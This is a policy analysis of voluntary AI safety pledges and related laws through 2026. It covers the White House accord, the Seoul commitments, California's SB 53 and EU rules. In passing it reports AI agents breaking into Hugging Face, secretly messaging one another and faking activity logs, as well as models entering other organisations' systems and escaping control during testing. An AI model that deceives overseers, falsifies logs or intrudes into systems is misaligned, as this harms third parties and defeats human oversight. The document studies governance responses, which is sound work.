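The main sanction for breaking the joint pledges was public complaint. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

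### What the companies signed in September 2026

By September 2026 the public had more reason to worry about AI, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

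On 29 September President Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, which an executive order renamed for official purposes the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Six people signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, are not on the list.

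The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control. The first monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps it from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

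This design is conventional, which is a point in its favour. Banks have long separated the people who run a control from those who check it, and European rules are similar. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers following the EU's code must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing the code is also voluntary, but it is a recognised way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines.

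The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found that the accord states no consequence for a company that ignores it, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that it names no auditors. The accord is also weaker than the Seoul text in one respect. The Seoul signatories promised not to release a model whose risks they could not contain, whereas under the accord's four layers companies are to find and fix problems, but no release depends on the result.

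### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but explained the phrase to reporters mostly in terms of incentives. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" and that the companies would be "policing each other". He thus expected the market and rival firms, rather than a regulator, to hold companies to the accord, and the government to step in after a misuse. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch offenders, and that he thought outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models.

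The events of that same day give little support to the idea that markets discipline AI companies. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, two months after admitting that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had paused some training after the incident, and Altman said the company would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but its survival was plainly not at risk.

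INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, is a better precedent for companies policing one another, but it could inspect every plant and was backed by insurers and a regulator. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not agree to inspect one another, and as competitors they would have good reasons to refuse.

Trump did not mention his administration's displeasure, which may be the pressure that matters most. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms, so a company that rejected the president's accord would have reason to worry. That kind of pressure can make companies sign and attend meetings, but it is less likely to make them act on an auditor's report that the president never sees.

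### The Senate bill blocked the same day

Hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill with mandatory rules. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Senators often make these requests knowing they will fail, in order to make an opponent object in public.

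Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposed AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

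Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. This objection deserves an answer, since a board that both writes and enforces standards can abuse its position or fall under the industry's influence. Cruz also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. He said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

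In mid-September, the draft bill from those talks would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But by the morning of the White House lunch the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the Republican John Kennedy had also sought unanimous consent, for an AI "kill switch" bill, and failed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill*.

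Kingdon's three streams describe the situation well. The incidents had supplied a problem, and Congress had proposals, including a House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. The political conditions were missing because the president opposed new rules and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. The White House could get six signatures on a one-page accord in the same policy window because nobody had to give anything up.

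### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force's leaders met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a timetable that evening.

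Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the accord's terms. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. By then it will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

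Dates make a vague promise easier to check. On 1 January a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be news. The first deadline is also only about three months after signing, compared with nine months after Seoul.

The terms set no deadline for the auditors to finish and do not specify what they must examine, how much access they need or what makes them independent. A company could hire a firm on 30 December to check whether it keeps proper records, or give a team like METR's full access to its systems for months, and either would meet the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company sets its own standards, due in January, and no one is responsible for deciding whether they are high enough. The auditors' reports go to the board, so the public may never learn what they found.

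The accord also requires more change from some companies than from others. OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside assessors, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the two companies may be able to meet the December terms largely by describing what they do now. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to change more. xAI's safety team was reportedly tiny for most of 2025, and an independent committee there would have to supervise a founder who controls the company. Four Grok scandals did not bring in a serious auditor, so the accord will have made a difference if SpaceX appoints one.

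### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters see such pledges as preparation for law. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis thought the companies' own rules could guide legislatures. Nobody yet knows how best to audit an AI developer, so a law written after a year of real audits would probably be better than one written before. Companies that already pay for auditors also have less reason to fight a law that requires their rivals to do the same.

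Critics think pledges take the place of law, because an official under pressure to act can ease that pressure by pointing to a signed document. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took as a sign that Sacks considered the job done. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put restraint before their share price. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Westphal and Zajac's research on executive pay gives the critics some support, since it found that companies that adopted a reform in name became less likely to adopt others.

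However, the accord did not kill the Senate bill, which already had little chance of passing. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported on 16 September that the chance for Congress to act before the elections was "essentially shut", and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described Washington's inaction the day before. The accord gave opponents of legislation an alternative to offer.

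The 2023 round offers evidence for both sides. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden turned a voluntary promise into a duty by ordering developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But Congress never put that duty into a statute, and Trump cancelled the order on his first day in office in January 2025. He brought back a version of the review in June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft would have given officials 90 days with a new model, and that the signed order gave them 30 after the industry objected. Warner said in Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The new review is voluntary, which left federal policy roughly where it was after the 2023 pledges.

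The Seoul pledges did more to shape binding rules. California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code is built around such frameworks. Legislators could require these frameworks without much resistance because most leading companies had already written one.

The Seoul example also shows that stricter requirements tend to get dropped before a pledge becomes law. In September 2024, four months after the summit, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 passed a year later without an audit requirement. It also kept the main weakness of the Seoul commitments that shaped it, by letting companies set and revise their own thresholds. If the same thing happens again, a future Congress may copy the choices the six companies make this winter about what an auditor may see.

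Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, the month of the accord's second deadline. Days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described an industry already preparing for Democratic control. Trump could still veto what the new Congress passes, but a Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee could call the six companies to a hearing and ask to see the auditors' contracts, which the accord gives nobody the right to do.

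### The five questions

| Question | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody directly | Nobody directly; California's attorney general can now enforce published frameworks | Nobody directly; officials might act if a company misstates its compliance |
| Who can change it? | Each company, by ignoring it | Each company, which writes and revises its own framework | Each company; the task force set dates by agreement |
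| Can outsiders see whether companies keep it? | In part; the average disclosure score was just over half | They can see whether a framework exists, but seldom whether a company follows it | They can ask who the auditor is; the findings go to the board |
| What does a breach cost? | Bad press | Bad press, and since January 2026 a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California | Bad press, and possibly the administration's displeasure |
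| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No clear case | No company is known to have stopped a model because of it | Too early; the first deadline is 31 December |

As signed, none of the three is a binding commitment, because any company can stop complying without anyone's consent. The promise to publish a framework became partly binding only when California's legislature wrote it into law. It will be hard to tell from the December announcements whether the accord is cosmetic, because hiring an auditor costs these companies very little. If an auditor's finding forced a company to delay a profitable model, and the finding was disclosed outside the company, that would be much better evidence that the accord has an effect.

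## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. Google has two rows because the sale of DeepMind and the Maven protest were separate occasions when different people could refuse something Google wanted.

| Case | Type of window | Who held bargaining power | What was promised | Legal form | Who can enforce it | How long it has lasted | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
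| Google, DeepMind sale, 2014 | Change of ownership | DeepMind's founders, until they signed | An ethics board and no military use | Contract and private promise | The founders, who became Google employees | The military promise gave way by 2026 | Yes, and it failed |
| Google, Maven protest, 2018 | Incident and staff revolt | Engineers | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Company policy | Nobody outside Google | Six years and eight months | Probably held in 2018; dropped in 2025 |
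| OpenAI, firing of Altman, 2023 | Leadership change | Staff and Microsoft | A new board and a review; in 2024, release from exit terms and a safety committee | Board decisions; written releases | The board; former staff in court | Releases and committee since 2024 | The old board's power failed; the rest has had no hard test |
| OpenAI, conversion, 2025 | Change of ownership | Two attorneys general | A committee that can halt releases, and a mission-only duty on safety | Agreements with two states; certificate of incorporation | Both attorneys general | Since October 2025 | No known halt; the information terms look weak |
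| Anthropic, split from OpenAI, 2021 | Leadership change and founding | The founders | A trust that elects most directors | Certificate of incorporation; trust agreement | The trustees | Since 2023 | No known conflict with management |
| xAI, Grok, 2025–2026 | Repeated incidents | Nobody inside; later, governments | Prompt review, monitoring, limits on images | Company policy | Nobody outside, except where a law applies | Review and monitoring failed within two months | Yes, and most failed |
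| OpenAI, Hugging Face, 2026 | Incident | Assessors and officials, weakly | Monitoring rules and outside assessors | Company policy; short contracts | The assessors, under their contracts | Since August and November 2026 | One assessor already objects to its scope |
| White House accord, 2026 | Industry-wide alarm | The administration | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Voluntary accord | Nobody directly | Since September 2026 | First deadline is 31 December |

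In these rows, no one outside management has used a safeguard to stop a profitable release. Apart from the assessors' short contracts, only three entries are still in force and are ones management cannot undo alone: OpenAI's 2025 terms, Anthropic's trust, and the release of former OpenAI staff from their exit terms.

### Four explanations

OpenAI's conversion differs from the other cases mainly because outsiders had power over something the company needed. The attorneys general could endanger $20 billion of SoftBank's money, and they obtained the only terms in the table that a public official can enforce in court. At xAI in 2025, nobody could withhold anything the company needed, so it chose its own promises and broke them.

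The sale of DeepMind fits this explanation worst. Its founders could have refused to sell, which gave them as much power as anyone in the table, but they accepted promises that they could no longer enforce once they worked for Google. The White House had a similar chance in 2026, after showing it could punish a developer, but it asked for a one-page document without penalties. Bargaining power seems to produce a lasting safeguard only if the people who hold it ask for something that will outlast it. Anthropic's trust is a milder exception because no outsider demanded it. But the founders gave up little at first, since the trust gained its right to elect directors only in stages, and they later kept 50.1% of the general vote.

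A text drafted in advance helped in some cases. The attorneys general built on a board resolution that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier, and European legislators added their ban on nudification apps to a bill they were already negotiating. In November 2023, the people bargaining over OpenAI had lists of proposed directors but no draft safety clause, and they got new directors. Google is the clearest exception, because Alex Turner's 25-page draft was ready before the company signed its Pentagon agreement and made no difference. A draft makes it easier to agree but doesn't give anyone a reason to agree. It also matters less when the change is simple. OpenAI released its former staff within six days, and a promise not to cancel their shares can be written without a specialist.

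The legal form of these promises explains much of the failure. Google's Principles, xAI's prompt review and Anthropic's pledge to pause were all policies that management could rewrite. Altman's firing fits this explanation least well, because OpenAI's management could not amend the board's power to dismiss him, yet staff and Microsoft made that power useless within five days. Anthropic's limits on military use are also an exception, because management could have dropped them at any time but kept them despite considerable harm to the company.

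Officials do not always need a special agreement to act, either. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, one of them, Alabama, announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama had no agreement with OpenAI, yet it acted five weeks before California served its own subpoena.

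Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had released former employees from its exit terms, but not whether it had provided the computing power it promised, which helps explain why it kept only the first commitment. xAI fits this explanation least well, because visibility did little there. Anyone could test Grok's limits on images, yet those limits still failed most of Reuters' tests. The tests mattered because governments that could block or fine the company could use them as evidence.

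Outsiders can also miss problems that arise during testing, because most of what they can check concerns released products. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had heard of only a few such incidents.

The conversion is the only row that does fairly well on all four explanations, so it can't show which of them was responsible. It is also untested on the point that matters most. Three of the eight rows concern OpenAI and involve many of the same people, so they are not independent evidence. The table is better at ruling explanations out than at confirming one. No single factor was enough, since each was clearly present in at least one case where it did not produce a binding commitment.

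### How the three kinds of window differ

Changes of ownership produced the most durable terms, probably because the parties had to rewrite legal documents anyway. Several people had to sign, and adding a clause was a small concession compared with losing the deal. But owners can also use these rewrites to entrench themselves, as when Anthropic's share sale gave its founders a special share that new stock cannot dilute. xAI's merger with SpaceX added no safety terms.

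These windows can also stay open much longer in negotiated transactions than in scandals, where they tend to last a few hectic weeks. Delaware's review of OpenAI lasted from October 2024 to October 2025, far longer than public attention usually does, because OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring without the officials' agreement.

Of the kinds of event compared here, leadership changes did the least for safety, though the research on minicomputer makers found that new chief executives made large changes more likely. OpenAI's safety committee came months after the bargaining over Altman's return. No new publicly known safety rule followed when all 11 of Musk's cofounders left xAI, or when Demis Hassabis gave up the top job at DeepMind. The exception is the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Leaving freed them to act as they chose, but very few people have that option.

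Incidents produced promises fastest. xAI announced review and monitoring about a day after its "white genocide" episode, and OpenAI published its monitoring rules 36 days after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Most of these promises were policies. An incident draws attention, and a company can often respond to that attention adequately on its own. Incidents may have a more lasting effect by bringing in outsiders, such as the officials now suing OpenAI and xAI under laws that predate either company's trouble.

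### Safeguards adopted without a crisis at the company

No scandal, sale or dismissal at Google prompted Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, so it is a useful comparison. If crises were the main source of lasting safeguards, rules made in calmer times should be rarer or weaker. DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google tests its models at intervals and is supposed to have a response ready before a model reaches one of these levels.

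On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges that a staff revolt had led it to make. It had adopted this framework quietly, and on the same day it published a second version with more detail on protecting model weights from theft. A third version, in September 2025, also covered models that could manipulate people on a large scale and gave more detail on models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

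The framework is still a policy that Google can change alone, and in the 2025 text Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic later used a similar argument to drop its pledge to pause. The framework is not known to have delayed a release.

Anthropic also made its pledge in a quiet period. It lasted two years and five months, while the pledges that Google made under pressure from its staff lasted more than four years longer. Two cases are weak evidence, and companies had much more to lose by being cautious in 2026 than in 2018. But these cases do not support the idea that a company's voluntary promises last longer when it makes them calmly. Companies may even find it easier to retreat from their promises in calm periods. In July 2026, KQED reported a warning by the Future of Life Institute that many leading developers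 were "quietly walking back" their safety commitments.

### The laws in force in December 2026

Statutes are a better counterexample to the view that lasting rules need a crisis. California's SB 53 came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts. State senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September. Public worry about AI had helped put the subject on the agenda, but no company was in crisis, and companies cannot repeal the law.

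| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No public case under it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None possible yet |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fine publicly known |

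Legislators gave up stronger requirements to get SB 53 passed. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that its penalties were larger than SB 53's. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators also removed from SB 53 a milder audit requirement that would have applied only from 2030. The final law mostly requires developers to publish information. They must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the law prescribes no particular standard.

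The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the law's incident rules, which did not cover it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to damage of more than $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

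Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the attack arguably fell outside this definition, mainly because the last condition is so hard to meet. On 10 August a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The outlet also describes METR's finding, published later that month, that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That finding considerably strengthens the case for deception. There is no public sign that the state reconsidered, and the condition about catastrophe would still be an obstacle.

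At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The governor's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. This is a fair reading of the text, but an awkward defence for a law intended to ensure that the state learns about loss of control.

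SB 53 does require some reporting on what happens inside companies. Large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report depends on having made an assessment, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, a company has a reason to make fewer of them or make them badly. The public will learn little either way, because although the office must publish yearly reports from January 2027, the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger a developer's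 security.

The protection for whistleblowers is firmer because employees can enforce it themselves. According to Latham & Watkins, employees may sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that limited who qualifies. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a problem may fall outside them. They apply to reports made to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, so a researcher who confides in an outside assessor such as METR gets little help. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI described roughly this situation.

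California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly brought a case under SB 53. His November suit against OpenAI includes an unfair competition claim, however, and California law allows such claims to rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still enter the case. The complaint already alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the kind of breach SB 53 was written to punish. Bonta has also been building up expertise, and The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that his office was setting up an AI oversight programme.

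The European rules carry much larger fines, up to 3% of annual revenue. Four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would bring in about $67 billion, making the maximum fine about $2 billion, far more than the $300 million cost of delay in the earlier example. The rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the developers' duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market and may not cover a model it only uses internally, possibly including the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

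All of these laws have some of the features that matter in the four explanations. An outsider can enforce them, drafts existed in advance, and managers can't amend them. They are weakest on visibility, at least for what happens inside a company before release. A rule that management cannot drop therefore does not require a crisis. But the rules made without a crisis left out audits, and those in the American states also set a very high threshold for reporting, because the companies that opposed stronger terms had little reason to concede.

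The attack on Hugging Face then changed the bargaining. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The request may be sincere, and stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed further AI bills by mid-September, including some on independent audits. If a modest law passes in a calm year, legislators can amend it when a later opportunity arises, which is quicker than starting from nothing. Congress could still override the states, as the Senate draft discussed in September would have done.

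### Preparing before a window opens

Several published proposals try to supply what was missing in the failed cases, and one group of them deals with how the company itself is governed. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. DeepMind's ethics board seems to have failed on most of these, and OpenAI's safety committee still has no guaranteed staff. Someone who settled these questions in advance could have a charter amendment ready for the next change of ownership.

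OpenAI's delayed public offering is an obvious opportunity to secure binding safety commitments, because the company will have to revise its legal documents and persuade cautious investors. Critics already have a list of requests. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta in May to revisit the 2025 agreement. The organisations had no leverage of their own at the time, but Bonta now has some because an unresolved lawsuit by the state makes the shares harder to sell.

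Investors could attach terms to their money. In 2023, dozens of venture capital firms backed commitments from the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, under which they would encourage the start-ups they fund to test and audit their AI. Start-ups can ignore this encouragement without penalty. A loan could be stricter, and lenders in other industries already vary the interest rate according to whether a borrower meets environmental targets.

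An interest rate adjustment may be too small to deter a breach. Suppose a developer borrows $20 billion at a rate that rises by a quarter of a percentage point for a year if an auditor reports a breach. The breach would then cost it $50 million. To match the $300 million that a developer saves by skipping a delay, the rate would have to rise by 1.5 points, which is steep for a large borrower. Paying an investment in instalments could be a stronger incentive. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on OpenAI's restructuring, which shows that investors can make billions conditional on governance. But that condition protected the investors' returns, and an investor who wants a quick release has a strong reason to waive a safety condition. The proposal therefore works best if someone else, such as an independent auditor, decides whether the company has met the condition and the investor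 agrees beforehand to accept the decision.

Plans for an accident are the most developed of these ideas. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a sequence of steps for developers to agree on before anything goes wrong. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told and pause similar work. They all study the problem and resume work once safety thresholds are met. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or law. Pausing together addresses the objection that a company which stops alone only helps its rivals. But rivals who agree to hold back products may look like a cartel under competition law, so officials would have to approve the scheme in advance.

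Governments can prepare as well. Wasil and colleagues, in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), examined how the US government would detect and handle three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. They borrowed from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials rehearse for events whose timing and details they can't predict. The first scenario seemed remote to many people at the time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later did escape, though they were much less dangerous than those in the scenario.

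An advance plan could also settle what investigators may examine. METR and Redwood Research negotiated their access after the attack, when OpenAI had the most to lose. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. An agreement signed the year before could have specified a longer period and covered the company's own conduct. OpenAI would have found such terms easier to accept before it knew what they would reveal.

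Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for the law. A developer would send a short notice at once and a fuller report after containing the problem. Their list of questions includes how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They would let developers report less serious events in anonymous, combined form, so that developers are not punished for finding problems. They would also give officials power to investigate and adjust the definition of a reportable incident as the technology changes.

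### The objection to rules made in haste

People who write rules under pressure tend to write them for the crisis they have just seen. The law professor Roberta Romano made a version of this argument about American corporate law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress quickly passed new rules for company boards and auditors. Romano argued that existing research gave little reason to expect several of these rules to work, and that legislators had adopted them because advocates had them ready.

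Her argument is a problem for anyone who recommends drafting in advance, because a prepared text may be a poor one that has simply waited longest. The other danger is that commitments may address the last failure and miss the next. xAI is a small example. Its promises of May 2025 dealt with altered prompts, but it blamed its July failure partly on outdated code. OpenAI's new monitoring rules concentrate on training and tests in which models use tools, which is where the July attack began, but the next serious problem may start elsewhere.

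John Coffee answered Romano and like-minded critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that the financial industry is well organised and its investors are not, so serious reform becomes possible only after a crash, and the industry weakens the new rules once attention fades. On this view, an imperfect rule passed in a crisis has to be compared with no rule, because a more careful version would never pass. Romano had proposed that emergency laws expire after a few years unless legislators renew them. Coffee objected that this would give the industry a second chance to defeat them under easier conditions.

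SB 53 complicates both arguments. Legislators had time, expert advice and a previous bill to learn from, yet the law didn't cover the first serious incident. They had to guess which events would matter, and they agreed to narrow terms. They weren't fixated on the last accident, since there had hardly been one. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though nobody can test that. Deliberation improves the wording of a rule, but it doesn't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet, and it gives opponents time to reduce what the rule requires.

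Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the choice in *Trust but Verify* as an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules need, and they want California to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. This approach is sensible if the legislature revisits the law. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and OpenAI's support should make updates easier as long as that support lasts.

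The objection applies much more strongly to detailed technical rules than to rules about who may inspect and who may stop a release. A requirement to monitor a model's written reasoning could become useless if models stop reasoning in words. The value of a committee's right to halt a release, or an official's right to see test records, does not depend on what the next accident looks like. A few weeks is enough time to adopt such powers if the text is ready. A body that already has the authority can then set the thresholds, test methods and reporting forms more slowly.
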